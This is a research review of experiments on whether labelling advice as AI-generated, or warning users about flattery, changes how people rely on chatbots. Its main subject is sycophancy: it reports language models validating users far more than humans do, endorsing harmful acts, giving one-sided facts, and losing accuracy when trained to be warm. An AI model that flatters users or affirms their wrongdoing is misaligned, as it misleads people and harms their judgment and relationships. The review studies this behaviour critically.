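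*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) counts following wrong advice ("detrimental adherence") separately from rejecting right advice ("detrimental override"). Researchers may have to create the wrong advice themselves. *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment* altered some official computer-security recommendations, because participants would eventually agree with advice that was always right, whatever its label.

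### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Before language models, research on computer forecasts and recommendations produced two findings that seem to conflict. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported *algorithm aversion*, in which people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes avoided it even when it forecast better than a human. In 2019, Logg and colleagues reported *algorithm appreciation*, a preference for an algorithm's judgment over a human's. *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, which reviews this literature, notes that people give algorithmic advice substantial weight, particularly when they are not experts.

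The same person can show both algorithm appreciation and algorithm aversion. Someone might give an algorithm's advice a weight of 0.4 and a human's 0.3 before seeing either adviser make a mistake. If seeing one mistake cuts the algorithm's weight to 0.1 but the human's only to 0.25, an experiment without mistakes will show appreciation and an experiment with them will show aversion.

People's reliance on AI advice also depends on the task. *Trusting the AI rather than the expert?* (Wunderlich, Reis and colleagues, 2026) describes a theory that people prefer an algorithm only if they think it is more capable than a human and see no need for personal treatment. Under this theory, people might prefer an algorithm for forecasting flight delays, but probably not for advice about a marriage.

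Recent evidence suggests that errors still reduce people's reliance on an AI more than their reliance on a human. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered reasoning questions, discussed some of them with GPT-5 or another participant, and learned the correct answer after each discussion. When the AI had been right on all four earlier questions, 90 percent of people followed its advice on the last one, compared with 55 percent when it had been right on only two. For human advisers, the figures were 51 and 45 percent.

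This resembles algorithm aversion, but people had followed the AI much more often to begin with, and even after two errors they followed it about as often as they followed a human who had made none. The experiment also did not isolate the effect of thinking the adviser was an AI. The researchers called every partner "an advisor", but 94 percent of those who talked to the AI recognized it, and its messages were about four times as long as the humans'. About half of the people with a human adviser thought they were talking to an AI, and this belief made no significant difference to how often they followed the advice.

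People can also hold errors against an adviser only if they notice them. In another experiment by Jones and colleagues, an AI got the first four questions either all right or all wrong. It then argued against a correct answer that the participant felt sure of. Among people who learned the correct answer after each conversation, 67 percent gave in to the AI that had been right and 21 percent to the one that had been wrong. Without that feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. People who ask a chatbot about a symptom or a contract often get no such feedback, or get it months later.

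On the last question, 42 percent of people gave in after a conversation with the AI, compared with 17 percent when the AI only stated its answer. The adviser was an AI in both cases, so the difference comes from its arguments.

### New labels on advice from language models

*Medical advice.* The experiments in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, which found lower ratings of empathy and reliability under an AI label, also measured willingness to follow the advice. In the second study, 1,230 people from a representative British sample read answers to four patients' questions, on subjects such as giving up smoking and having a colonoscopy. They were at least 0.31 standard deviations less willing to follow the advice when the label named an AI, even if the label also said that a doctor had revised the answers.

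A physician had checked all the answers for accuracy, so the lower willingness suggests that people were rejecting good advice. The study cannot show whether the label would also have protected them from bad advice. The participants were also judging advice given to somebody else, and had nothing to lose by saying they would ignore it.

The one behavioral measure showed no clear difference. At the end, 18.5 percent of the AI-label group and 19.3 percent of the human-label group saved a link to the platform that had supposedly produced the answers. With 410 people per group, the true difference could be as large as about 5 or 6 points in either direction. Saving a link also shows curiosity about a service more than a decision to follow its advice.

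A doctor's use of AI can lower people's stated trust in the doctor. *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* found that people were less willing to book an appointment with a doctor who used AI for diagnosis (3.16 points) than with one whose description did not mention AI (3.61 points). Willingness was lower even when the doctor used AI for administration.

*Personal and societal problems.* Böhm, Jörling and colleagues (2023), in *People devalue generative AI’s competence but not its advice*, found that an AI label can make people rate an adviser as less competent without lowering their opinion of the advice. In their first study, 1,003 Americans read a recommendation on a problem such as global warming or pandemic preparedness, written by ChatGPT or a human expert. Half were told who had written it. Participants who weren't told rated ChatGPT and the human expert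 as equally competent, while those who were told rated the AI at 4.95 and the human at 5.47 on a seven-point scale. Naming the author did not change how participants compared the recommendations or whether they would share them, and equivalence tests ruled out all but a very small effect.

Two further studies used only ChatGPT's advice, on personal goals such as saving money or exercising more. People who were told that an AI had written the advice again rated its author as less competent, but their intention to follow it did not change significantly. The equivalence tests in these studies were inconclusive, and the published statistics do not rule out an effect of about a quarter of a standard deviation.

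The medical study found a larger loss, probably because it compared the AI with a licensed doctor. In these two studies, Böhm and colleagues compared an AI label with no label, so the comparison text did not benefit from a doctor's authority. A doctor's label signals qualifications, like the "expert" label in the conspiracy experiments. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), people rated the same AI-written advice 0.47 standard deviations higher in overall quality when it had an "Expert" label than when it had no label.

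The content of advice may matter more than whether it is labeled as coming from an AI or a person. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* found that people considered advice from a nurse more credible than advice from an AI, but that whether the advice seemed intuitive mattered more. This is worrying, since sound medical advice can be counterintuitive.

People are most reluctant to use an AI when they have to choose an adviser before reading any advice. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, 642 participants chose the AI in 27.4 percent of ethical dilemmas when they had seen no advice. When they could read good advice from both sources, with the sources named, they chose the AI's in 46.8 percent. *Me vs. the machine?* reports a similar contrast. People said they did not want personal advice from an AI but rated ChatGPT's advice above human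 advice, though by a smaller margin when they knew its source. Asking people only whom they would consult may therefore underestimate how much they rely on a chatbot once they have read its answer.

Böhm and colleagues cite research by Leib and colleagues in which people followed advice that encouraged dishonesty as much when it came from an AI as when it came from a human. This differs from overreliance, because someone who cheats at an adviser's suggestion has not necessarily made a factual mistake. They may have wanted an excuse to cheat, which an AI seems to have provided as well as a human did. If so, a warning that AI makes mistakes would do little to stop them.

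To measure reliance without asking about it, Wunderlich and colleagues had 273 people, many of them active in the sport concerned, estimate each team's chance of winning matches at the 2024 Olympics. Before most estimates, participants saw a figure supposedly from an AI or an expert. The researchers had set this figure somewhat too high or too low, with about 15 percentage points between the two versions.

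Participants' own estimates were 4.75 points higher when they saw the high figure than when they saw the low one, about a third of the gap between the two figures. This is comparable to a weight of advice of 0.3, although participants gave no first estimate. The shift was 1.3 points larger for the AI than for the expert, with an interval from about −0.5 to 3.1, so the data rule out all but a small advantage for the expert. Yet when asked which source had helped most, 29 percent named the expert and 17 percent the AI, so stated trust would have given the wrong impression of which source people followed more.

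### Crossing the label with right and wrong advice

Most of these studies varied the label without measuring its effect separately for right and wrong advice. Others varied the accuracy of the advice but not the label. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants could not tell AI-written answers from doctors' answers, and rated even the inaccurate AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors'. Those ratings suggest a risk of overreliance, but they cannot show whether a label would reduce it.

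In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (Van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025), participants saw X-rays alongside a verdict, "Fractured" or "Not fractured", and had to quickly agree or disagree. The verdict was right about 60 to 65 percent of the time. It supposedly came from an AI in one half of the session and from humans in the other. The humans were other participants in the first experiment and trained radiologists in the second.

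| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Supposed human adviser | Other participants | Radiologists |
| People analyzed | 46 | 46 |
| Agreed with right advice | 82% | 84% |
| Agreed with wrong advice | 26% | 22% |
| Extra time taken over AI advice | 90 milliseconds | 47 milliseconds |

The label had little effect on agreement. The clearest difference was in the second experiment, where people accepted a correct "Not fractured" 92 percent of the time when it was labeled as coming from radiologists and 88 percent when it was labeled as coming from the AI. In both experiments, the best-fitting statistical model had no interaction between the label and whether the advice was right. But the method used to choose that model favors simple ones, so it could have missed a small interaction.

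Van Maanen and colleagues interpret the slower responses as caution, meaning that people needed slightly more evidence before accepting or rejecting what an AI told them. This caution did not make them noticeably better at rejecting the AI's errors. However, the researchers had chosen the X-rays on which fractures were easiest to see, so participants could often judge for themselves, whereas a patient has less to check a chatbot's answer against. The advice was also a one-word verdict, so it contained no argument that could mislead participants, as a chatbot's fluent explanation might.

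### Science posts that gained credibility by being false

An experiment published in 2026 tested whether labeling posts as AI-generated changes how credible people find them. In spring 2024, 433 people in China each read eight posts about food safety and disease prevention that GPT-4 had written in the style of Weibo, a social network similar to X. Four were accurate and drew on articles from an official site that debunks rumors, while the other four presented such rumors as science. Some posts, chosen at random, carried a line of red text at the top: "Attention: The content was detected as being generated by AI". Participants knew that some posts were wrong, and rated each one's credibility from 1 to 5.

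The label made it harder for people to tell true posts from false ones, although the researchers had expected it to help. The published coefficients imply that it lowered the credibility of true posts by 0.21 points and raised that of false posts by 0.71. People rated true posts 0.84 points above false ones without the label and 0.09 points below them with it, though the 0.09-point difference could be due to chance.

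On the food posts, the label raised the credibility of false claims even among people with strong objections to AI, though by less (0.69 points) than among people with relatively mild ones (1.42 points). Those with strong objections also marked true posts down more.

A crossover like this does more harm than a uniform loss of trust. In the invented table, when people rely less on all advice, they miss more good advice but also avoid more bad advice, and they still make 70 percent of decisions correctly. With the crossover, they miss more good advice and follow more bad advice, and they make only 60 percent correctly. A crossover is also harder to correct. If people trust all AI advice too little, evidence that it is usually accurate could help. After a crossover, raising trust would make people believe even more false posts, and lowering it would make them reject even more true ones.

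The proposed explanation is that the label makes readers think of AI as objective, which makes false claims that sound factual more credible, and also as cold, which makes true posts that need careful explanation less credible. But readers did not know which posts were true, so the label could affect the two kinds differently only if their text differed. The researchers had asked GPT-4 to write the true posts in a conversational style and the false ones in a pseudo-scientific style. The crossover may therefore depend more on style than on truth, and a false post in a conversational style might lose credibility under the same label.

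Another possibility is that the label made people unsure, so they chose ratings nearer the middle of the scale. The study used true posts that had scored above 3.5 in a pretest and false posts that had averaged between 1.5 and 2.5. A shift towards the middle would lower ratings of the true posts and raise ratings of the false ones, which is what happened. If the false posts started at their pretest scores, their ratings rose to between 2.2 and 3.2 with the label, around or below the midpoint. Many readers may have gone from disbelieving a claim to being undecided about it, and fewer to believing it.

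The result also comes from only four false posts. The label's effect was about 1.05 points for food but, judging by the overall average, about 0.4 for disease prevention, so other posts could give quite different results. Each participant could see labeled and unlabeled posts side by side, and may have assumed that a person had written the posts without a label.

This single study is a good reason to test AI labels on false content before relying on them, but a weak basis for predicting their effects elsewhere. The X-ray experiments found no such crossover, though they used a different task and a different population. Nobody in the Chinese experiment acted on a post or asked a question in response to one. A similar notice in a chat window would tell few people anything new, so it might not make false answers more believable or true answers less believable.

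## Does knowing it is an AI protect people from flattery?

Someone who asks a chatbot whether they were wrong to skip a friend's wedding usually can't check the answer. If the chatbot says they did nothing wrong, they may believe it partly because they want it to be true. Remembering that the reassurance comes from a machine may not protect them. In the best test so far, people trusted a flattering reply less when it was labeled as coming from an AI, but the label did not detectably change the reply's effect on their judgment.

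### How often models take the user's side

That test comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first counted how often language models affirm what their users have done. This affirmation of the user's actions and self-image can occur even when a model contradicts what the user wrote. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model answers "You did what's right for you", the model disagrees with the statement but still validates the person.

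The team gave 11,587 prompts to 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and had another language model judge the replies. On general requests for advice, humans affirmed the user's action 39 percent of the time and the models about 87 percent, a gap of 48 percentage points. The paper's summary says that AI affirmed users "49% more often", which understates the gap if read as a relative increase. On Reddit posts where readers had voted that the poster was in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51 percent of the time. On statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, they affirmed the act 47 percent of the time.

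For the advice requests and the harmful acts, these rates count only replies that clearly affirmed the action or clearly declined to affirm it. Only 1,432 of a typical model's 6,560 replies about harmful acts did either, so it affirmed the act in roughly a tenth of all its replies about them. That is much less than half, but still a lot for acts of this kind.

### The same flattery from a human or an AI

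Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In one of them, Study 2b, 801 participants each imagined being in one of four disputes, adapted from Reddit posts in which readers had judged the poster to be wrong. Each participant read a reply that either defended what they had done or agreed with the readers' verdict. An AI had written all the replies, but the researchers told some participants in each group that another person had.

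Participants then wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. They also rated how far they were "in the right" and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing. The table shows how much each factor changed these ratings, which used roughly seven-point scales.

| | Flattering instead of critical reply | Human instead of AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +1.55 | No significant effect |
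| Willingness to repair | −1.04 | No significant effect |
| Quality of the reply | +0.90 | +0.64 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.68 | +0.56 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.68 | +1.09 |
| Intention to return | +0.96 | +0.67 |

Participants clearly noticed the label, since it affected their trust in the adviser's integrity more than flattery did. Although they trusted an adviser labeled as human more, its flattery was not detectably more persuasive. Similarly, an AI label on political messages can reduce their credibility with little effect on attitudes.

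Cheng and colleagues conclude that people are "just as susceptible" to flattery from either source, which is slightly too strong. The data rule out complete protection from the AI label, but the label could still protect people modestly. The 95 percent interval for flattery's effect on feeling in the right runs from 1.21 to 1.88, so the interval for the interaction between flattery and the label would extend at least half a point on either side of its estimate. Even if that estimate were exactly zero, the AI label could have removed about three tenths of flattery's effect.

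The experiment also included only disputes in which the flattering reply was wrong by the Reddit readers' standard, so it could not detect whether an AI label makes people reject reassurance they deserve. The advice experiments that used only right answers also tested only one side of the question.

The other two experiments did not vary the label. In Study 2a, with 804 people, Cheng and colleagues made the style of the reply either warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. Flattery again made people feel more in the right (by 2.07 points), and the style did not significantly affect their judgments. In Study 3, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight turns. Those who got the flattering version felt 1.03 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship than those who got the critical one.

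The effects in Study 3 may be smaller because participants knew their own conflicts well. They are also harder to call harmful, since some participants were probably in the right and had no reason to apologize.

Cheng and colleagues also analyzed letters that participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. After a critical reply, 75 percent of participants apologized or admitted fault in their letter, compared with 50 percent after a flattering reply. Writing a letter is closer to real behavior than giving a rating, although participants did not have to send it.

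### Does flattery work because the adviser seems objective?

In Study 2b, flattery made people feel more in the right and less willing to make repairs, and both effects were stronger in those who saw the adviser as more objective. Participants often described flattering models as "objective", "fair" or "honest", although the models had only repeated the participants' own views. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the common belief that machines are objective makes flattery from an AI more dangerous.

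That is plausible, but the evidence for it is correlational. The researchers randomly assigned the replies and the labels, but not how objective the adviser seemed. People may have rated the adviser as objective because the reply had persuaded them, a problem that also applies to perceived neutrality in the COVID-19 experiment by Ballot and colleagues.

If perceived objectivity does strengthen flattery, an AI label could make the adviser seem more impartial, as the machine heuristic predicts, but also less trustworthy, and the two effects could cancel out. The COVID-19 experiment is evidence against the first effect, since the supposed human seemed more neutral there. A direct test would give a randomly chosen group a reason to doubt the adviser's objectivity and then measure whether flattery loses its effect.

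### Warnings about flattery

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, came close to running that test. They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with GPT-4o, which had instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable". One group saw no notice. The others saw one of three banners above the chat throughout the conversation:

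- *AI banner:* the chatbot is an AI and not a human.
- *Sycophancy warning:* the chatbot is an AI that "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong".
- *Warning with harms:* the same warning, plus a statement that this has been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

The plain AI banner had no detectable effect on any measure. As with the British banner on political chatbots, people probably already knew they were talking to an AI, so Study 2b is better evidence on the effect of belief.

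The two warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot, how objective they thought it was and their intention to use it again. They did not significantly change how much people felt they were in the right or how willing they were to make repairs.

Whether the warnings' effects are small depends on how large flattery's own effect is. This experiment could not measure that, because everyone talked to the flattering model. The nearest comparison is the live chat in Study 3, which used the same kind of conversation. The first column below shows its results in standard deviations, calculated using the published intervals. The other columns give the banners' effects, with 95 percent intervals for the two judgments.

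| | Flattery in Study 3 (derived) | AI banner | Sycophancy warning | Warning with harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | about +0.64 | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
| Willingness to repair | about −0.26 | +0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) | +0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |
| Trust in integrity | about +0.27 | Not significant | −0.18 | −0.16 |
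| Intention to return | about +0.31 | Not significant | −0.15 | −0.11 |

On these figures, the sycophancy warning offset about two thirds of flattery's boost to trust and half of its boost to the intention to return, but only about an eighth of its effect on people's sense of being in the right. This supports the researchers' view that a warning changes what people think of the chatbot more than it changes the chatbot's influence on them.

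We can be less sure that the warnings had no meaningful effect on judgment. Ibrahim and colleagues decided in advance that an improvement would have to be at least 0.15 standard deviations to matter, and that they would conclude a banner had failed only if its interval ruled out an improvement that large. For willingness to repair, the intervals rule this out for the AI banner (at most 0.14) and the warning with harms (at most 0.09), but not for the sycophancy warning (up to 0.17). For feeling in the right, where a lower score is an improvement, the intervals for both warnings include improvements larger than 0.15 (up to 0.19 and 0.20), and the AI banner's interval ends at 0.15 after rounding.

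Three of the six results are therefore inconclusive and a fourth is borderline. The limit is also wide for willingness to repair. Flattery reduced that willingness by about 0.26 standard deviations in Study 3, so a warning could undo more than half of that reduction and still count as ineffective.

The experiment is also a weak test of the objectivity explanation, because the warnings lowered perceived objectivity by only 0.11 standard deviations. If each standard deviation of perceived objectivity adds 0.72 points to flattery's effect on feeling in the right, as the coefficient in Study 2b would imply, the warnings would have reduced that effect by 0.08 points, or about 0.05 standard deviations. Even with 2,610 people, the experiment could not reliably detect such a small change.

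The warnings could still help indirectly, because people who are less inclined to return to a flattering chatbot may hear less flattery over time. But the experiment measured only what people said they would do. It also had no group that saw a warning while talking to a balanced chatbot, so it could not test whether the warnings lower trust in good advice just as much.

### Why seeing through flattery may not be enough

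People also respond to flattery from other people when they know it is insincere. Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far* describes experiments on this that Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta published in 2010. Participants read a new department store's advertisement, which praised their sense of style. Most recognized the praise as a sales tactic and rated the store lower when they had time to think. But their *implicit attitudes*, the quick reactions they had not reasoned about, remained more favorable. These reactions were better than their considered opinions at predicting whether they said they would shop there or join the store's club.

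In one of these experiments, 55 students read such a leaflet and were asked about the store again three days later, according to the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, where the work was done. Flattery had less effect on people who had first written about a trait they valued in themselves, and more on those who had written about one they wanted to change. Chan and Sengupta therefore attribute its effect to people's wish to think well of themselves. If that also holds for chatbots, people who feel bad about themselves when they come to an AI would be the most open to its flattery, and a banner would not change how they feel.

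Ibrahim and colleagues propose a similar explanation for their own results. A warning changes people's considered opinion of the chatbot, while flattery may work by making people feel understood and cared for, and neither warning reduced those feelings. They also suggest that people may accept that chatbots flatter others but doubt that chatbots are flattering them.

The comparison with the department store is imperfect because the store's flattery improved people's attitude to the flatterer, whereas the chatbot's flattery changed what people thought of their own conduct. Chan and Sengupta also compared quick reactions with considered ones. Participants in the warning experiment could think about every answer, so their judgments of themselves were considered too, but the warnings still had little effect on those judgments.

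A simpler explanation is that a warning doesn't add the information that a flattering reply leaves out. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's perspective. A user who takes the warning seriously may ignore the chatbot's agreement, but then they only return to the view they held before the chat. They still haven't heard how their friend might have felt about the wedding.

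### Does flattery push people, or does criticism pull them back?

This explanation matters for Cheng and colleagues' results because they compared flattery with disapproval. They had no neutral condition, partly because participants often took "neutral" replies as agreement. The 1.55-point effect in Study 2b therefore combines any influence of the flattering reply with any influence of the critical one. If most of the effect came from the criticism, even a warning that completely removed the influence of flattery would have reduced it only slightly.

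Other experiments help separate the effect of believing one is talking to an AI from the effect of what it says, although none of them varies whether participants are told it is an AI. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people. In the first, participants discussed gun control with GPT-4o, which was instructed to validate their view, instructed to challenge it, or given neither instruction. According to *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026), a comparison group talked to it about cats and dogs.

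*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the flattering chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme, and the challenging one made them 2.28 points less extreme. Flattery therefore accounted for a little over half of the gap between them. The flattering chatbot also made people 4.04 points more certain. The chatbot without special instructions had no significant effect on extremity.

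The third experiment separated validation from facts. A flattering chatbot made attitudes more extreme than a challenging one did when both supplied facts, but there was no detectable difference when they offered only validation or disagreement. Validation did make the conversation more enjoyable. Most of the persuasion therefore seems to come from one-sided facts. A selective list of true facts is harder to discount than a compliment because the user has to know which facts are missing.

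People may not realize that anything is missing. Participants in these experiments saw the flattering chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased. Yet people can recognize flattery when asked to rate it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations more sycophantic than less sycophantic ones, a very large difference. Users may be able to recognize flattery but not think to look for it when a chatbot agrees with them.

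### When a flattering AI still moderates people

Conlon and Schwardmann (*AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, 2026) found that ordinary AI advice can reduce the differences between people even though it favors what each of them already thinks. About 1,500 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much to invest in shares or how much of $3 to give to a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or talked with a chatbot for a few minutes before deciding. The chatbot behaved either like an ordinary commercial assistant or more sycophantically.

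The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, since 62 percent of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Without a chat, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 1.03 standard deviations apart on average. The ordinary chatbot reduced this gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. The more sycophantic version, with 77 percent supportive considerations, reduced it by 0.03, which is not significantly different from zero. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82 percent of whom had predicted that the ordinary chatbot would widen the gap.

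Sycophancy therefore influenced people, but the ordinary chatbot also raised enough opposing considerations to outweigh that influence. On questions with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot made people 0.12 standard deviations more accurate. The balance of arguments predicted people's choices better than the chatbot's flattering tone did, which is consistent with the political experiments.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and allow for it, and are misled only when a chatbot flatters more than they are used to. If so, knowing how AI behaves would give people some protection. In support, they found that the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap more among people who used AI at least weekly. But frequent users may differ in other ways, such as being better at asking questions, so the result doesn't show that experience taught them to discount flattery.

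*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulated users who reasoned perfectly from everything a chatbot wrote. Those who suspected that the chatbot might flatter them became convinced of false beliefs much less often than those who did not suspect it, though it still happened to some. Real people reading a banner during an argument about their own behavior are unlikely to do as well.

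The decision experiment and Cheng and colleagues' experiments differ in too many ways to contradict each other. How much someone chooses to invest has little to do with whether they are a good friend, so people may care less about being told they are right. Cheng and colleagues also told their flattering model to side with the user, while their critical model sided against the user, so neither resembles an assistant that offers some arguments on each side.

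### Flattery over several weeks

If people learn to discount an AI's flattery, the flattery should affect them less as they use the AI more. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* includes a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. Most had 12 conversations about personal problems with a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, and the rest had no AI. For the neutral version, a second model removed validating language from the replies. Comparing the flattering version with the neutral one therefore isolates the effect of affirmation better than comparing it with a disapproving version would.

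Participants felt increasingly understood by the AI over the three weeks, and this feeling grew faster with the flattering version. By the end, people using that version felt almost as well understood by the AI as by the people in their lives, with an average difference of 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 for those using the neutral version. Users of the flattering version also came closer to preferring the AI over friends and family for advice.

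People who talked to the flattering AI were slightly less satisfied with their contact with other people, rating it 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The researchers planned this comparison in advance as exploratory, so it needs replication. Both groups spent about the same amount of time with others, which suggests that flattery changed how people felt about others' company more than how often they sought it. The researchers think the AI raised the standard by which people judged their friends. Their analysis supports this, but it relies on correlations between ratings that they did not randomize.

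People who trusted AI advice less at the start of the trial were not detectably less affected on its main outcomes. This fits the results of the label and warning experiments, in which lower trust gave little or no protection.

The flattering version did not make people significantly more certain of their views, or less humble about them, than the neutral version did. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with a flattering AI did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more than one with a neutral AI did. These results suggest that some of the large effects in Cheng and colleagues' experiments came from the critical replies. If so, a flattering adviser may do harm mainly by taking the place of someone who would have objected.

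Many users would not choose an AI that objects to what they say. When 500 people tried all three versions without knowing which was which, 54.6 percent most wanted to continue with the flattering one. They mostly said it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, and they were no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most useful advice. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people likewise trusted and respected an objective AI less than an ordinary one, although their confidence in their opinions rose about as much with both.

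However, participants in the decision experiment found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, so users may want about as much flattery as they already get. Users of sycophantic chatbots may also learn less. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), beginners who worked on problems with a less sycophantic chatbot corrected more of their mistaken beliefs than those with a more sycophantic one. The Korean article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* ("It is people who choose the AI that agrees"; Lee, 2026) describes a study by Hall and Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot. People enjoyed an agreeing chatbot more, but those with a challenging one wrote longer messages and felt that they had learned more.

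## What do tests of the model alone miss?

Developers and researchers usually measure sycophancy by sending a model a fixed set of prompts and scoring its replies, without involving any users. Such a *model-only evaluation* measures content, so it can show that one model flatters more than another, but not whether the flattery changes what anyone thinks or does, or whether knowing that it comes from an AI makes a difference.

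### What the scores measure

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, built a test of what they call social sycophancy. A reply is socially sycophantic if it does too much to protect the user's "face", the self-image that the user wants to keep up. It can do this in four ways:

- *Validation:* it tells users that their feelings or views are justified.
- *Indirectness:* it hedges instead of giving clear advice.
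- *Framing:* it accepts the user's account of the situation without questioning it.
- *Moral sycophancy:* it takes the user's side in a conflict, whichever side that is.

For the first three, another language model marks each reply 1 if it shows the behavior and 0 if it doesn't, and marks a human's reply to the same prompt in the same way. The model's score is the average difference:

S = average over all prompts of [mark for the model's reply − mark for the human's reply].

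For example, on 3,027 requests for advice, the 11 models tested validated the user in 72 percent of replies and humans did so in 22 percent, which gives a validation score of 0.50.

Moral sycophancy can be measured without a human reply. The researchers took 1,591 Reddit posts in which readers had cleared the poster of blame, and had GPT-4o retell each conflict from the other person's side. A model counts as sycophantic on a pair of posts if it clears both people. On average, models did so in 48 percent of pairs, with individual models ranging from 15 to 68 percent. This method avoids having to decide who was right, but it assumes that GPT-4o kept the facts that made the other person blameworthy. If the retelling played down those facts, a fair judge might also clear both people.

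Even as a measure of content, such a score can be wrong for the product people use. Researchers usually reach a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software use the model, while the public uses an app or website that may add its own instructions. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, ran ELEPHANT prompts through both. Across the four behaviors, ChatGPT was sycophantic 63.6 percent of the time through the API and 81.6 percent through the consumer interface. Claude's rate rose from 45.4 to 63.8 percent, while DeepSeek's fell from 68.3 to 60.5 percent. Testers can solve this problem by testing the consumer product, which doesn't require recruiting participants.

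Some behaviors also take several turns to appear. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) had one model play a user and talk to the model under test for five turns. Their test, AnthroBench, uses 960 such conversations to look for 14 human-like behaviors, including expressions of empathy and claims to have feelings or a body. For nine of the 14, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening reply.

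The team also checked the test against people's judgments in a separate study, in which 1,101 participants talked to a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro instructed to show either many of these behaviors or few. On a five-point scale, participants rated the version with many behaviors 4 for human-likeness and the version with few 3.25. The behaviors therefore affect how people see a model. But the researchers had made these two versions very different. The four ordinary models they tested had similar profiles, so people might not notice the differences between them. The study also did not measure whether seeing a model as human-like led to attachment or harm.

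### Warmth, accuracy and what the user writes

Model-only tests can find problems that nobody was looking for in a product. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models on about 3,700 replies rewritten in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning the same. They asked the original and warm models questions with checkable answers, on subjects such as medicine and common falsehoods.

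The warm models' error rate was 7.43 percentage points higher on average. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief ("I think the answer is London") and to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. Training three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style caused no similarly consistent rise in errors, which suggests that the warmth, not the retraining itself, was responsible. A developer who ran only two standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics would have missed most of the increase in errors, because scores on those tests barely changed, except that the smallest model did worse on general knowledge.

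This result also shows that a model's errors depend on what users write about themselves, which may depend on whether they believe they are talking to an AI. In the small experiment by Warren-Smith and colleagues, people wrote more emotional messages when they thought they were writing to a chatbot. If that holds more widely, this belief could make a warm model less accurate by changing what users write. A test with fixed prompts cannot detect this effect, because the researchers write the user's side of the conversation.

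### From a score to an estimate of harm

The harm from sycophancy depends on how often it occurs and how much each occurrence matters. Let r(b) be the share of real conversations that contain a sycophantic reply when users hold belief b about their partner, and let d(b) be the average harm that such a reply does to them. Then

expected harm per conversation = r(b) × d(b).

A model-only evaluation estimates r for the prompts its designers chose. It doesn't measure how strongly people respond to the replies (d), whether believing they are talking to an AI changes that response (d compared across beliefs), or whether that belief changes what they write and therefore which replies they get (r compared across beliefs). Developers may try to fill this gap with user ratings, but then they also need to know whether those ratings reflect harm.

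In the invented example below, 1,000 people who are at fault in a quarrel consult each of two models. The harm is that some do not apologize when they otherwise would have.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic replies on test prompts | 60% | 60% |
| Sycophantic replies in real conversations | 60% | 75% |
| Drop in the chance of apologizing after a sycophantic reply | 5 points | 20 points |
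| Apologies lost per 1,000 people | 30 | 150 |
| Average user rating, out of 7 | 5.1 | 5.6 |

Models 1 and 2 have the same sycophancy score, but Model 2 does five times as much harm. Model 1 replies with something kind and then describes how the other person may feel, while Model 2 lists reasons why the user was right. Model 2 also has a warmer manner, so people tell it more about their distress, and it responds to those messages with more flattery. A developer who used the ratings to decide between the two models would choose the more harmful one.

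If a reminder that Model 2 is an AI halved the effect of each sycophantic reply, there would be 75 more apologies per 1,000 people, but the model's score would still be 60 percent.

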